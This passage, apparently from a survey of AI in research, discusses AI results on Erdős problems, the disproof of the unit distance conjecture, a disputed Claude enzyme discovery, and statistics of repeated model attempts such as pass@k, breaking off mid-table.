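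Problem 397 shows how little some of the questions required. Write x(n) for the number of ways to choose n objects from 2n, so that x(1) = 2, x(2) = 6 and x(3) = 20. The question is whether a product of such numbers can equal a product of different ones in only finitely many ways. The answer is no. Since x(n + 1) is always 2(2n + 1)/(n + 1) times x(n), a few lines of algebra confirm that

x(a) · x(2a + 2) · x(c) = x(a + 1) · x(2a) · x(c + 1), where c = 8a² + 8a + 1.

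Taking a = 2 gives x(2) · x(6) · x(49) = x(3) · x(4) · x(50), and every larger whole number a gives another example. Aletheia found a simple counterexample, and GPT-5.2 Pro later found the same one. Someone then noticed that the problem was a variant of a question from China's 2012 team selection test for the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school pupils.

The answer to problem 1089 was an offhand remark in a 1981 paper whose authors seemed unaware that they had answered one of Erdős's questions. Feng and colleagues find it highly plausible that people had also found the "new" solutions earlier but never published them because they seemed unimportant. If so, the sweep contributed mainly by covering questions that experts had not thought worth their time. Feng and colleagues believe the right expert could easily have answered any of these questions.

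### Sweeps with a proof assistant

Expert time was the main limit on the Gemini sweep. In *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*, Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues (2026) used Lean rather than experts to check proofs. Their best agent resolved nine (2.5 per cent) of the 353 statements of open Erdős problems in *Formal Conjectures* (2026), an open-source library of mathematical questions written in Lean.

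The reported cost is a few hundred dollars per problem. If that applies to every problem attempted, the total would be about $106,000 assuming $300 each, or nearly $12,000 per resolved problem.

A much simpler agent, which alternated between writing a proof and reading Lean's output, solved the same nine Erdős problems but cost more to run on the hardest ones. According to The Decoder, most of the Erdős problems remained unsolved, and the successes clustered in areas where Lean's library is mature and problems can be broken into manageable parts.

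Even with Lean, it was still difficult to determine what Erdős had meant. The agent settled problem 741 for some meanings of "density" but left another open, and it resolved only a variant of problem 138. *Formal Conjectures* includes easy variants partly to catch errors. If a model disproves a simple case that mathematicians know to be true, a definition is probably wrong.

Tsoukalas and colleagues also tried 492 conjectures from the encyclopedia of integer sequences and reported proofs of 44, or 9 per cent, although their public repository holds only 38. Adamczewski later ran three general-purpose models once on each of the same conjectures, with a limit of $50 per attempt. Claude Opus 4.8 resolved 30 per cent, GPT-5.5 26 per cent and Gemini 3.5 Flash 22 per cent. GPT-5.5 solved none of Bloom's 68 selected conjectures, with a limit of $300 per conjecture.

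Either neglect or difficulty could explain this contrast, and the comparison can't separate the two. Few people had studied the integer sequences, while many had worked on Bloom's problems. But Bloom also chose his problems because they looked hard, and nobody chose the sequence conjectures for that reason.

*From Solvers to Research* notes that, for its October 2026 release, OpenAI reported posing about 4,000 problems and then selecting and combining the outputs into 372 groups of related results. The ratio of groups to problems, about 9 per cent, isn't a success rate, because a group may contain several claims or alternative proofs. OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts on 7 October after a sign error invalidated a construction they shared. The survey did not check the remaining claims or OpenAI's Lean proofs.

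### The community record

Tao set up a public wiki to record AI contributions to the Erdős problems. It is no longer updated, and its latest data are from 30 June 2026. According to *From Solvers to Research*, 124 entries describe work in which people had no significant part. People knew of comparable earlier literature from the start for 38 of these and found it afterwards for 25, so about half of the largely autonomous results resembled earlier published work. Nobody had identified such literature for the other 61, though that number may still fall if somebody finds earlier papers.

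The wiki has another 132 entries for work in which people played a significant part, 84 for literature searches and 185 for translating results into Lean. These counts depend on which kinds of work people chose to record. The wiki doesn't count failed attempts, and its entries include partial, incorrect and unverified results, so the counts aren't a measure of how often AI succeeds. A problem can also appear in several categories.

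One of the best-known cases is Erdős problem 728, which Barreto and Price gave to GPT-5.2 Pro in January 2026. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) describes it as the first Erdős problem that an AI system had solved autonomously with no earlier solution found. The problem's wording was ambiguous, and it wasn't clear that the first proof settled the version Erdős intended. GPT-5.2 Pro then extended the argument, and Aristotle, a proof-writing system from the company Harmonic, produced the final version in Lean.

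The solution to Problem 728 was new, but Barreto, who is also one of Feng's co-authors, stresses that its argument closely follows earlier work by Carl Pomerance. Barreto says the same of several similar problems, whose solutions also closely follow earlier human arguments. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) likewise describes 728 as a minor problem that was solved with known methods.

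### Telling neglect from difficulty

This evidence supports Bloom's view that many early successes were small changes to known techniques, applied to forgotten problems. He makes an exception for three famous problems, which are the unit distance conjecture and problems 146 and 183. Adamczewski and Bloom call the solution of these three a watershed in AI's ability to do meaningful research.

Neglect also does not easily explain why Problem 1196, on sets of whole numbers in which none divides another, stayed open. Mathematicians had worked on it for 60 years, according to Physics World's *AI-led solutions of Erdős problems spark debate over the future of mathematics* (2026). Price gave GPT-5.4 Pro only the problem statement, and the model found a proof of less than a page by departing from the probabilistic approach that people had inherited from Erdős. *LeanMarathon* reports two separate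 formalisations of the result, so its correctness is not in serious doubt.

Calling a problem neglected because a model solved it easily is circular, so one needs evidence of how much attention it received before the solution. Papers on the problem itself are probably the best evidence of attention, especially those with partial results, because they show that capable people tried and how far they got. Citations can mislead. Hundreds of works cite the source of problem 339, yet the problem was obscure enough for its solution to go unnoticed. A lack of papers is only weak evidence of neglect, since mathematicians seldom publish attempts that produced no results.

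A problem's age is a poor guide to how much work specialists have put into it. *The Gold Rush in AI4Math* (2026), a survey of papers that acknowledge help from AI, lists claimed disproofs of a conjecture from 1979 and a question from 1981. Specialists may have worked on either problem for forty years, or it may have gone unnoticed in an old paper.

Erdős's prizes are useful because he set them long before language models existed, and the amount reflected how important or difficult he thought a problem was. A large prize also attracts people, so many have probably tried the problems that still carry one. But Erdős could misjudge a problem. Bloom's own list of hard and interesting problems includes many with no prize and leaves out some with large ones.

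Experts can avoid hindsight bias by judging problems before they are solved. Bloom chose his 68 conjectures while they were all unsolved, and he required that a solution to any of them be worthy of a high-level journal if a person had produced it. Most were already well studied, so models that could solve only neglected problems should have solved hardly any. People and models have since solved 17, which suggests that neglect isn't the whole explanation. This doesn't settle how difficult the solved problems were, because Bloom allowed that some might have surprisingly simple solutions. A stricter forecast would estimate the probability that experts could solve each problem with known methods in, say, a month. Researchers could then check whether the problems that models solve are mostly those with high probabilities.

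Feng and colleagues claim that the right expert could easily have answered their questions, but they made this claim after seeing the answers. A fairer test would give suitable specialists a week to work on the problems without seeing the new solutions. If most of them succeeded, the problems' neglect would be a good explanation for the model's lead, whereas if most failed, the model must have contributed more than time spent on them.

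Such tests may become harder to arrange. Alon, who estimates that he has solved a few dozen Erdős problems, told Quanta Magazine that he has stopped trying because there is no point now that AI solves them. If other experts stop trying too, the fact that a problem remains open will become weaker evidence that experts have found it hard.

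## Connections between distant fields

In 1986 Don Swanson, an information scientist at the University of Chicago, argued that the published literature implies conclusions nobody has drawn, which he called "undiscovered public knowledge." One group of researchers may show that A changes B, while another shows that changing B relieves C. Together their papers imply that A might relieve C, but someone has to read both to draw that conclusion.

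Swanson's best-known example concerns Raynaud's syndrome, in which cold makes the small arteries of the fingers and toes contract until the skin turns white and numb. Some researchers had reported that dietary fish oil makes blood less viscous and its platelets less likely to clump. Others had reported that similar changes in the blood might help people with Raynaud's. He compared 25 articles on fish oil with 34 on Raynaud's. A reader could not have got from one set to the other by following citations, and no earlier publication had proposed fish oil as a treatment.

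Swanson's reading produced only a hypothesis, because an effect on the blood might still be too weak to help a patient. *Fish-oil dietary supplementation in patients with Raynaud's phenomenon* (1989) describes a later trial in which researchers at Albany Medical College randomly assigned 32 people to fish oil or an olive-oil placebo. Swanson quotes their conclusion that the supplements "may improve tolerance to cold exposure and delay the onset of vasospasm". The trial was small, but it supported his hypothesis.

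### Counting pairs of fields

If research were divided into 100 fields, there would be 100 × 99 / 2 = 4,950 pairs of fields. Someone who knows two fields well covers one pair, and someone who knows five well covers ten. A model with a working knowledge of all 100 covers every pair.

The number of possible pairs overstates the model's advantage, because nearly all pairs yield nothing. Suppose that each of 100 fields has 1,000 results worth knowing, which makes 4.95 billion pairs of results from different fields, and that one pair in ten million leads to something new. Testing every pair would yield about 495 discoveries and, at a dollar per pair, cost $10 million per discovery.

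Adding a quick screen that costs a hundredth of a cent per pair, discards 99.9 per cent of the pairs and keeps half of the good ones reduces the total cost to about $5.4 million for roughly 250 discoveries, or $22,000 each. The whole saving comes from better judgement about which pairs to test, since the model's knowledge is unchanged.

Starting from a particular problem also helps, because someone with one question in one field has only 99,000 results from other fields to try on it. Most of the successes in this report began with a question that a person had already posed.

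### Combining two stored facts

A model may have stored both facts needed to make a connection and still fail to combine them. Researchers study this with questions that require two successive recalls. To name the capital of the state that contains Dallas, a model has to recall that Dallas is in Texas and then that the capital of Texas is Austin. If it must answer immediately, it has to make both recalls in a single pass through its layers, but if it can write first, it can write "Texas" and start the second recall from that word.

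*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey et al., 2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, names the capital of the state containing Dallas. The researchers found internal activity that represented Texas, although the model never wrote the word. When they replaced that activity with the activity for California, the model answered Sacramento instead of Austin. The model can therefore identify the state and recall its capital in a single pass, at least for famous facts.

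Language models often fail to combine facts they can recall separately. In *Measuring and Narrowing the Compositionality Gap in Language Models*, Press and colleagues (2022) found that when GPT-3 models could answer each half of a question separately, they still got about 40 per cent of the combined questions wrong. Larger models recalled more single facts, but this failure rate did not fall. It fell when the model wrote out the intermediate question and answered it first.

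Biran and colleagues (2024), in *Hopping Too Late*, found a likely reason that models sometimes fail to connect one fact to the next. A model sometimes works out the intermediate fact only in its later layers, after the layers that could have used it to retrieve the next fact. When the researchers copied the intermediate result back to an earlier layer, many of the wrong answers became right.

Questions about famous places are an imperfect test, since the training text may contain the combined answer. Balesni, Korbak and Evans avoided this problem in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2025) by training models on invented facts. When two such facts came from separate documents, the models could combine them only if they wrote out their reasoning. When one of the facts was real, they could succeed without writing it out. Swanson's example resembles the case where the models failed,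 because its two halves were in papers that did not mention each other. A model that has read both literatures may therefore not connect them until something leads it to write both halves down.

Newer models can combine more facts in a single pass. In an informal test from January 2026, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt asked models questions such as which element's atomic number equals the age at which Nikola Tesla died. Gemini 3 Pro answered about 60 per cent of the two-step questions without writing out any reasoning, compared with about 10 per cent for GPT-4. Gemini's score fell to about a third on three-step questions. A proof that joins two fields takes far more steps, so models still need to write out their reasoning to produce one. They would also have to work out which facts to combine, which Greenblatt's questions specified.

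### Patel's question

*Dwarkesh's Question* (2025), a Marginal Revolution post by the economist Alex Tabarrok, discusses a question the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel had been asking his guests. Why had models that had memorised nearly everything people had written not made "a single new connection that has led to a discovery"? Patel thought even a moderately intelligent person who had memorised that much would notice, for example, that two things cause the same symptom, and see a cure. His example is very close to Swanson's.

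Tabarrok joked in 2023 that the models had made such connections and nobody had asked for them. By February 2025 he was less sure, and Patel reported hearing no good answers. People offered weak counterexamples, such as an anecdote about a model helping with one step of a chemical synthesis. Mathematicians who read o3-mini-high's traces similarly complained that the model soon ran out of approaches.

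Gwern, a pseudonymous essayist, suggests that models lack anything like a wandering mind. A person's thoughts drift in idle moments and occasionally connect two memories. A model's parameters stay fixed after training, and it computes only when prompted. Gwern proposes a loop that continually draws pairs of concepts from memory and prompts a model to find non-obvious links between them. A second model would reject the poor ideas, and the system would store the rest for later combinations.

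Most of this work would be wasted, a cost that Gwern calls a "daydreaming tax". Developers might recover it by training cheaper models on the ideas that survive. But the plan depends on how well the second model filters ideas, like the screen in the calculation above. If that model accepted too many, the memory would fill with false connections, and the loop would build on them.

The software engineer Sean Goedecke considers two other explanations. Models may need to carry out physical experiments, though he points out that this wouldn't explain a lack of new mathematics. Or perhaps nobody has built the right harness for producing ideas, as companies have for writing software.

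### The unit distance conjecture

The disproof of the unit distance conjecture in May 2026 is the clearest example of a model connecting distant fields, and most of its steps use only school algebra. The conjecture concerns how many pairs among n points in the plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Points spaced one unit apart along a line give n − 1 such pairs, and a unit square grid gives about 2n.

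In 1946 Erdős found that a finer grid gives more pairs of points one unit apart. In a grid with spacing 1, a point well inside has four neighbours at distance 1 but 16 at distance √65, because 65 = 1² + 8² = 4² + 7². If you shrink the grid by a factor of √65, those 16 neighbours are one unit away, which makes about 8n pairs in a large grid of n points. For larger n, you can replace 65 with a number that is a sum of two squares in more ways.

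The best grids give about n^(1 + C/log log n) unit distances, where C is a constant. The exponent approaches 1 as n grows, but extremely slowly. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does essentially better. If he was right, every sufficiently large set of n points has fewer than n^1.01 unit distances, and the same holds for any other fixed exponent above 1. The best proven upper limit, from 1984, is a constant times n^(4/3).

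According to OpenAI (2026), its model proved that, for some fixed δ above zero and infinitely many n, some arrangement of n points has at least n^(1 + δ) unit distances. The original proof gave no value for δ, but the Princeton mathematician Will Sawin later showed that 0.014 works. The result concerns very large sets, since n^0.014 is only about 25 even for 10^100 points.

Erdős's construction depends on how primes factor among the Gaussian integers, the numbers a + bi where a and b are whole numbers and i is the square root of −1. The grid point (4, 7) corresponds to 4 + 7i. The primes 5 and 13 factor as 5 = (2 + i)(2 − i) and 13 = (3 + 2i)(3 − 2i). Multiplying a factor of 5 by a factor of 13 can give (2 + i)(3 + 2i) = 4 + 7i or (2 + i)(3 − 2i) = 8 − i, and both points lie at distance √65 from the origin.

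Including another prime that factors in this way, such as 17, doubles the number of neighbours at the chosen distance. But the next suitable primes are 29, 37 and 41, and they keep getting larger. Each doubling therefore requires enlarging the grid more than the last one did, so the exponent falls.

To avoid needing larger primes, the model replaced the Gaussian integers with a sequence of larger number systems, called number fields. Two fractions specify a Gaussian number, while a number in one of these fields takes 2f fractions, where f can be as large as one likes. In a suitable field, a single prime such as 101 breaks into f pairs of factors instead of one. Each pair offers another choice, so the number of choices grows with f.

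Suppose, using invented figures, that the field for a given f yields 1,000^f points, each with 2^f partners one unit away. Raising f by one multiplies the number of points by 1,000 and doubles the number of partners per point. Each of the n points therefore has about n^0.1 partners however large f becomes, so the exponent for the number of pairs stays at about 1.1 instead of falling.

Two losses could cancel this gain. As f rises, the whole numbers of a field usually become sparser, so fewer fit into a region of a given size. Also, some combinations of factors don't multiply to an actual number in the field. One can sort the combinations into classes so that dividing one member of a class by another always gives an actual number, but with too many classes, each may hold very few members.

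In the 1960s, Evgeny Golod and Igor Shafarevich showed how to build fields that limit both losses. These fields form an infinite tower, in which each field contains the one below, and the sparseness per dimension never exceeds a fixed bound. The number of classes therefore also grows slowly enough that there are more choices than classes.

The last step returns to the plane. Each number in such a field has f complex values, each of which is a point in a plane. The construction takes the numbers whose f values all lie within a fixed distance of a centre, and plots one value of each. It then uses pairs that differ by a number of length 1. In these particular fields, a number with length 1 in one of its f values has length 1 in all of them. Adding it therefore moves every value by one unit, including those not plotted, and most of the resulting pairs stay within the fixed distance.

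### Why geometers had not found it

Nine mathematicians checked the proof and wrote a companion paper, *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026), which gives a shorter argument and their separate reactions. Noga Alon writes that it would be fair to say every mathematician in combinatorial geometry had thought about the problem. Erdős offered $500 for an answer either way, so ordinary neglect can't explain why it stayed open.

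Most of that effort probably went into proving the conjecture. Erdős consistently believed it, and mathematicians had shown that a similar statement holds for most other ways of measuring distance in the plane. Gowers had thought about the problem a little and says it never occurred to him to look for a counterexample. Bloom says that to succeed, a person would have needed to work on the problem seriously, be willing to doubt Erdős, trust number fields as a way to generalise the grid, and know enough class field theory to see that suitable towers exist. Many people met one or two of these conditions, but meeting all four would have taken an unusual career.

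Someone who tried number fields would soon have met a discouraging result. Sawin explains that the natural way to generalise Erdős's grid is to fix one field and take points from larger and larger regions. This gives Erdős's rate again for every field, so nothing suggests that changing the field could help. The improvement appears only if one fixes the size of the region and lets f grow.

Jacob Tsimerman of the University of Toronto had come close. He made no progress when he looked for a counterexample using fields with a limited f. He also considered letting f grow but found the prospect "very scary", because there are many ways to set up the calculation and intuition gives little guidance. He says in Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet* that AI systems can "play for longer and in more treacherous waters than mathematicians without getting overwhelmed".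 The AI's persistence may therefore have mattered as much as its breadth of knowledge.

The abridged reasoning trace that OpenAI published shows where the model connected geometry to number theory. The model had observed that the best arrangements can always use algebraic numbers, though perhaps of enormous degree. It then wrote that this degree might be a source of counterexamples and added, "Number fields deserve a closer look." Arul Shankar, a number theorist and one of the nine, notes that the model spent most of the trace trying to disprove the conjecture and moved quickly through ideas from many areas. Once it reached the crucial idea, it worked methodically. This resembles the two-step experiments because a written thought about geometry prompted the model to recall something from number theory.

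### What was new in the proof

The individual tools were old. Alon and colleagues trace the sorting into classes to an idea recorded by Jordan Ellenberg and Akshay Venkatesh, and the towers to Golod and Shafarevich. Farshid Hajir, Christian Maire and Ravi Ramakrishna had already built towers with stronger properties than the proof needed. Other mathematicians had used towers to construct error-correcting codes and dense packings of spheres. Those problems involve many dimensions, where the fields in a tower are an obvious source of points, whereas the unit distance problem involves only two dimensions.

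The companion paper identifies two novelties: the use of fields of ever higher degree in a problem about the plane, and the pair of lemmas that make this work. Shankar calls the result a "very 'human' proof" and extremely ingenious. Bloom was slightly less surprised once he learned that it was a counterexample. He suspects that some people in the area will be a little disappointed, since a proof of the conjecture would probably have needed new geometric tools. Sawin considered extending the construction to two related problems, on the number of distinct distances in the plane and on unit distances in space, and found serious obstacles in both.

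Gowers suggests measuring how much invention the proof required by the shortest list of hints from which a suitable expert could reconstruct it. A list of k yes-or-no hints gives roughly 2^k possibilities to search, so persistent search can reach a proof that needs few hints, but each extra hint doubles the work. For this proof he suggests three hints: look for a counterexample, generalise Erdős's construction, and use fields of increasing degree with primes of limited size. Others may be necessary, but he guesses that the list is fairly short. He expects that Larry Guth and Nets Katz's work on distinct distances would need a much longer one. He admits to "speculating wildly", and nobody has computed such a measure for any of these proofs.

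Melanie Matchett Wood, another of the nine, believes that the same group of experts would have found a counterexample if someone had assembled them a month earlier and asked for one. Her claim has the same weakness as Feng and colleagues' remark about their easier problems, because she made it after reading the answer. Tsimerman warns that people are always tempted to call a proof obvious once it is complete. But Wood adds that nobody had any particular reason to assemble that group or ask it for a counterexample. If she is right, the model contributed by bringing the relevant knowledge to the right question, which no person had done.

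### Can models do it again?

One success on a famous problem doesn't show how reliably a model makes such connections. OpenAI was testing the model on a collection of Erdős problems and didn't say how many it had tried. It later published a chart of how often its models solved this problem with different amounts of computation, but those rates cover only one problem, which OpenAI already knew its model could solve.

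Another company's model provides some further evidence. *Stellar Colosseum* (2026) describes a harness in which many agents share a record of partial results, objections and failed attempts. Its developers used it to run Gemini 3.1 Pro on the unit distance problem, without internet access. After 15 rounds of exploration, it produced a 22-page draft that used the same central idea of towers of number fields. Google had released the model before OpenAI's announcement, so its training data should not have contained the proof. But this was a single run by people who knew the conjecture was false. They also describe the draft as "pursuing" an improved bound, which is weaker than a checked proof.

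Patel's claim that models had made no new connection leading to a discovery no longer holds for mathematics. The unit distance proof also weakens some of the proposed explanations. OpenAI describes the model as general-purpose, with no harness for searching through proof strategies, so the software Goedecke described as missing wasn't essential. Tabarrok's joke is only a partial explanation. The model also had to improve, since the Gemini sweep of December 2025 included every Erdős problem then marked open and did not settle this one.

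Gwern's point holds up better, because a person posed the problem decades earlier and OpenAI gave it to the model. Patel had imagined something closer to a reader who notices a cure unprompted.

### The enzyme dispute

A biological result from September 2026 looks more like noticing an oddity. Anthropic announced in *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) that Claude had found an unfamiliar molecular system in viruses that infect bacteria, "with only high-level direction from our scientists". CRISPR is the bacterial system behind the best-known gene-editing tools, and biologists first noticed it as an odd repeating pattern in DNA.

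Anthropic's biologists asked Claude to look for interesting new reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. Goel (2026), in *Claude AI discovers CRISPR-like gene-editing system*, reports that about 950 agents examined more than 200,000 of these enzymes in 21 hours and narrowed some 3,500 candidates to 20. One agent, reading raw DNA, noticed evenly spaced repeats beside the gene for an unusual enzyme and recognised the resemblance to CRISPR. It then searched the literature for earlier descriptions.

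Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues named the system ART in *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*. Their laboratory work showed that the repeats are highly active during infection and appear as separate short RNAs. Nobody has established what the system does or shown that it can edit genes, and the work has not passed peer review. The enzyme was already known, so the claimed discovery is its association with the repeats and a partner gene.

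Within days, Mario Rodríguez Mestre of the University of Copenhagen said that his group had already made "essentially the same finding". He says in The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) that the group had been sharing its research with Claude. The Insider's Russian-language report *«Открытые» ИИ Anthropic ферменты биолог Марио Родригес Местре четыре года изучал* gives his account that he first found the enzymes in 2022, and that his group identified the associated RNAs more than a year before the announcement, using the same experimental data that Claude later located. He had uploaded drafts of his thesis and a manuscript about the enzymes.

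Mestre does not accuse Anthropic of deliberately taking his work. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, he thinks information about his research may have entered the model's training data, or Anthropic's scientists may have supplied more prior knowledge and direction than the word "autonomous" suggests. He finds the second explanation more plausible. Anthropic replied that it knew of no earlier publication describing ART, that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations, and that its biologists had no access to those conversations. NDTV's *Did AI Discover A New Gene-Editing Tool?* notes that there is no established evidence that Anthropic used his unpublished work.

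Both groups may be telling the truth. They examined some of the same public data, and independent researchers often reach the same result. Claude's literature search could not have found an unpublished thesis, so the system could have appeared new even though a group in Copenhagen already knew about it. Yoon and colleagues say the session transcripts show Claude identifying the family directly from its DNA. That is good evidence that the agent examined the repeats, but training could still have influenced what it selected to report.

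Even if the discovery was independent, it is weaker evidence of a connection between distant fields than the unit distance proof, because biologists who study bacterial defences know about both reverse transcriptases and CRISPR. Ilya Finkelstein, a molecular biologist at the University of Texas at Austin, told CNN that AI is better at a "needle in a haystack search" than at an "imaginative breakthrough". He added that the lead author used to work in the laboratory of Jennifer Doudna, who shared a Nobel Prize for CRISPR.

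Mestre's dated drafts could show what his group knew and when, but not how Claude reached its result. An outside investigator would need the complete prompts and transcripts to determine that, and permission to search the training data for Mestre's unpublished findings.

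## Repeated attempts and the check that selects among them

A language model chooses each word partly at random, so it can attempt the same question many times in different ways. How much repetition helps depends on the chance that one attempt succeeds and on whether a checker can pick out a successful attempt.

Suppose each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability p, independently of the others. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p, and k attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The probability that at least one of them succeeds is therefore

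pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

If each attempt is independent and has a 1 per cent chance of success, the chance of at least one success is 63 per cent in 100 attempts and 95 per cent in 300.

Nobody knows p in advance, so researchers run n attempts, count the c correct ones and estimate pass@k from those. Using c/n in place of p gives a result that is too low on average. The standard estimator instead considers every group of k attempts that one could draw from the n, and calculates what share of the groups contain a correct attempt:

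pass@k ≈ 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. If two of ten attempts are correct and k = 5, there are 252 possible groups, and 56 of them contain no correct attempt. The estimate is 78 per cent, compared with 67 per cent from using c/n. This estimator is unbiased, which means that its average over many repetitions of the experiment is the true pass@k. It works only for k up to n.

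### Why an average misleads

Benchmarks usually report an average success rate over all their problems, but the formula needs the success rate on each problem. Suppose that 20 per cent of the problems in a set have p = 0.3, 30 per cent have p = 0.01 and the other half have p = 0. One attempt at each problem solves 6.3 per cent of them on average. The table compares this mixed set with one in which every problem has p = 0.063.

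| Attempts per problem | Coverage of the mixed set | Coverage if every p = 0.063 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.3% | 6.3% |
| 10 | 22% | 48% |
| 100 | 39% | over 99% |
| 1,000 | 50% | nearly 100% |

Coverage of the mixed set never passes 50 per cent, because no number of attempts solves a problem with p = 0.

Real benchmarks resemble the mixed set. In *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, Iyengar (2026) examined attempts by Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model from 2024, at 128 competition-style problems from the MATH benchmark. The model's average success rate per attempt was 27 per cent. If every problem had been equally hard, ten attempts would have solved 96 per cent of them. They actually solved 61 per cent, because the model almost never solved 44 of the problems.

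Repeated failures can't prove that p, the chance that a single attempt succeeds, is exactly zero. If p is 0.03, there is about a 5 per cent chance that 100 attempts will all fail, so 100 failures are good evidence only that p is below about 0.03. Someone who has seen 100 failures therefore can't tell a problem that needs 1,000 attempts from one that the model will never solve.

### Ten thousand attempts per problem

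In the best-known experiment on repetition, *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) ran several models up to 10,000 times on each problem. Llama-3-8B-Instruct's coverage, the share of problems it solved at least once, rose from 82.9 per cent after 100 attempts to 98.4 per cent after 10,000 on 128 MATH problems. On a set of competitive programming problems, the coverage of the smaller Gemma-2B rose from 0.02 per cent to 7.1 per cent.

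Some of the gains on MATH are probably lucky guesses, since the test compared only final answers. The tiny Pythia-160M solved 0.27 per cent of the MATH problems at the first attempt and 57 per cent within 10,000 attempts. Brown and colleagues read 105 of Llama-3-8B-Instruct's correct answers on easier school problems and found sound reasoning in over 90 per cent, but they reported no such check for Pythia or for MATH. Even with 10,000 attempts, none of the Pythia models solved a single programming problem.

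The negative logarithm of coverage often fell roughly as a power law, a·k^(−b), where k is the number of attempts. When coverage is high, this quantity is close to the share of problems left unsolved. The power law is puzzling because the pass@k formula implies that the chance of failure on any single problem falls exponentially, which is much faster.

In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) attributed the difference to how p varies across problems. After k attempts, the model has probably solved most problems with p well above 1/k and few with p well below it, so the unsolved share depends on how many problems have a p smaller than about 1/k. If that number shrinks as a power of 1/k, the unsolved share also follows a power law. With an exponent b of 0.3, every tenfold increase in attempts halves the unsolved share.

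They proved that, under mild conditions, the power law appears exactly when the density of problems near p = 0 behaves like p^(b−1). On the MATH problems, they confirmed that the failure rate on each problem fell exponentially with the number of attempts, and that the distribution of p had the required shape. In simulations where they knew the true exponent b, estimating it from the distribution of p gave about a tenth of the relative error of fitting a curve directly to coverage. Such forecasts still assume that p is small but not zero for the hardest problems.

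Newer results on harder tasks also show success concentrated on certain problems. In October 2025, GPT-5 Pro was run twice on FrontierMath's Tier 4. Each run solved six of the 48 problems, but the two together solved only eight, according to Epoch AI. If every problem had been equally hard for the model, two independent runs should have solved about 11 between them. Other models had solved only one further problem, bringing the total to nine. GPT-6 Astra has since solved nearly all of the corrected set, which suggests that a better model can make a hopeless problem easy much more efficiently than more attempts can.

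Models of similar ability tend to fail on the same problems, which limits the gain from switching between them. Iyengar found a correlation of 0.80 between the success rates of Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-7B on individual MATH problems. If their failures had been independent, dividing the attempts between them would have added about five percentage points to the success rate, but the actual gain was 1.6. He also examined the results of 175 systems on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 bugs in real software, and found 26 that no system fixed. Some of the 26 may have faulty tests. In a related set, Brown and colleagues found that 11.3 per cent of the problems had tests that could give different results for the same solution.

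### Many short attempts or one long one

A model can spend its whole budget on one long attempt, repeatedly criticising and revising its work, instead of starting afresh each time. In *When Does Longer Reasoning Help?*, Hasan, Jain and Samin (2026) compare the two approaches by splitting success into discovery (finding a workable strategy) and execution (turning that strategy into a complete proof).

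They divide the budget into equal blocks. Let α be the chance that the model finds a strategy in a given block if it has not yet found one. Let ε(m) be the chance that it completes the proof within m blocks, counting the block in which it found the strategy. A strategy found in the first of K blocks leaves K blocks for execution, one found in the second leaves K − 1, and so on. The chance that an attempt of K blocks succeeds is therefore

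s(K) = α·ε(K) + α(1 − α)·ε(K − 1) + … + α(1 − α)^(K−1)·ε(1).

Take a budget of two blocks and α = 0.1. The better choice then depends on execution.

| Once the model has a strategy | Two attempts of one block | One attempt of two blocks |
|---|---|---|
| It always finishes in the same block | 19% | 19% |
| It finishes in the same block half the time, otherwise in the next | 9.75% | 14.5% |
| It finishes in the same block half the time, otherwise never | 9.75% | 9.5% |

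The long attempt does better in the middle row because it gives the model time to finish. In the last row, extra time does not help with an unfinished proof, but a fresh start offers another chance. Hasan and colleagues prove that if discovery is rare enough and execution improves with time, a single long attempt is the best use of the budget.

They tested this on 57 olympiad problems, 35 of them from 2026 competitions, with a budget of eight blocks of 200,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). To measure execution separately, they gave the model a sketch of a correct strategy in at most 25 words. Each model attempted each problem three times, for a total of 171 runs. With the sketch, GPT-5.5 completed 162 proofs in the first block and only six more by the eighth. Claude Opus 4.8 completed 113 in the first block and 153 by the eighth, so it often needed more time to carry out a strategy it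 had been given.

This difference affected how well short attempts predicted long ones. For a single unaided attempt of eight blocks, a forecast that treated every block as a fresh start was typically off by about two proofs for GPT-5.5 and seven for Opus. Including the measured execution times reduced the error for Opus to about three.

The method did less well on Meta's Muse Spark 1.2. With the same total budget, Muse solved 93 of 171 cases in four attempts of two blocks each, compared with a forecast of 78.5, and 77 in two attempts of four blocks each. Muse ended 38 of its 171 unaided runs early without a correct proof, after failing to find any gap in what it had written. This may be one reason it solved more cases with more, shorter attempts.

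GPT-5.6 Sol graded the proofs, and a panel of International Mathematical Olympiad medallists agreed with its grades on 48 of the 50 they checked. The results may not carry over to open problems, because Olympiad problems have fairly short solutions and nobody can write a sketch for an unsolved problem. Gowers's three hints for the unit distance proof are a sketch of this kind, but he wrote them after reading the proof.

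### Does training add solutions or make them likelier?

Developers usually train a reasoning model further with reinforcement learning. For mathematics, the model attempts problems with known answers, and a program marks the attempts. Training then makes the model more likely to produce the correct attempts and less likely to produce the wrong ones. This raises the success rate of a single attempt, but researchers disagree about whether it gives the model new solutions or only makes it produce more often those it could already find. If no solutions are new, the base model, meaning the model before reinforcement learning, would find the same ones given enough attempts.

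*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested this by comparing pass@k before and after training. If training adds solutions, the trained model should stay ahead at large k. Instead, the trained models fell behind their base models, which had up to 32 billion parameters, on mathematics, programming and visual problems. The table gives the results for Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B on 821 competition-level problems that it had not trained on.

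| Stage of training | One attempt | 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
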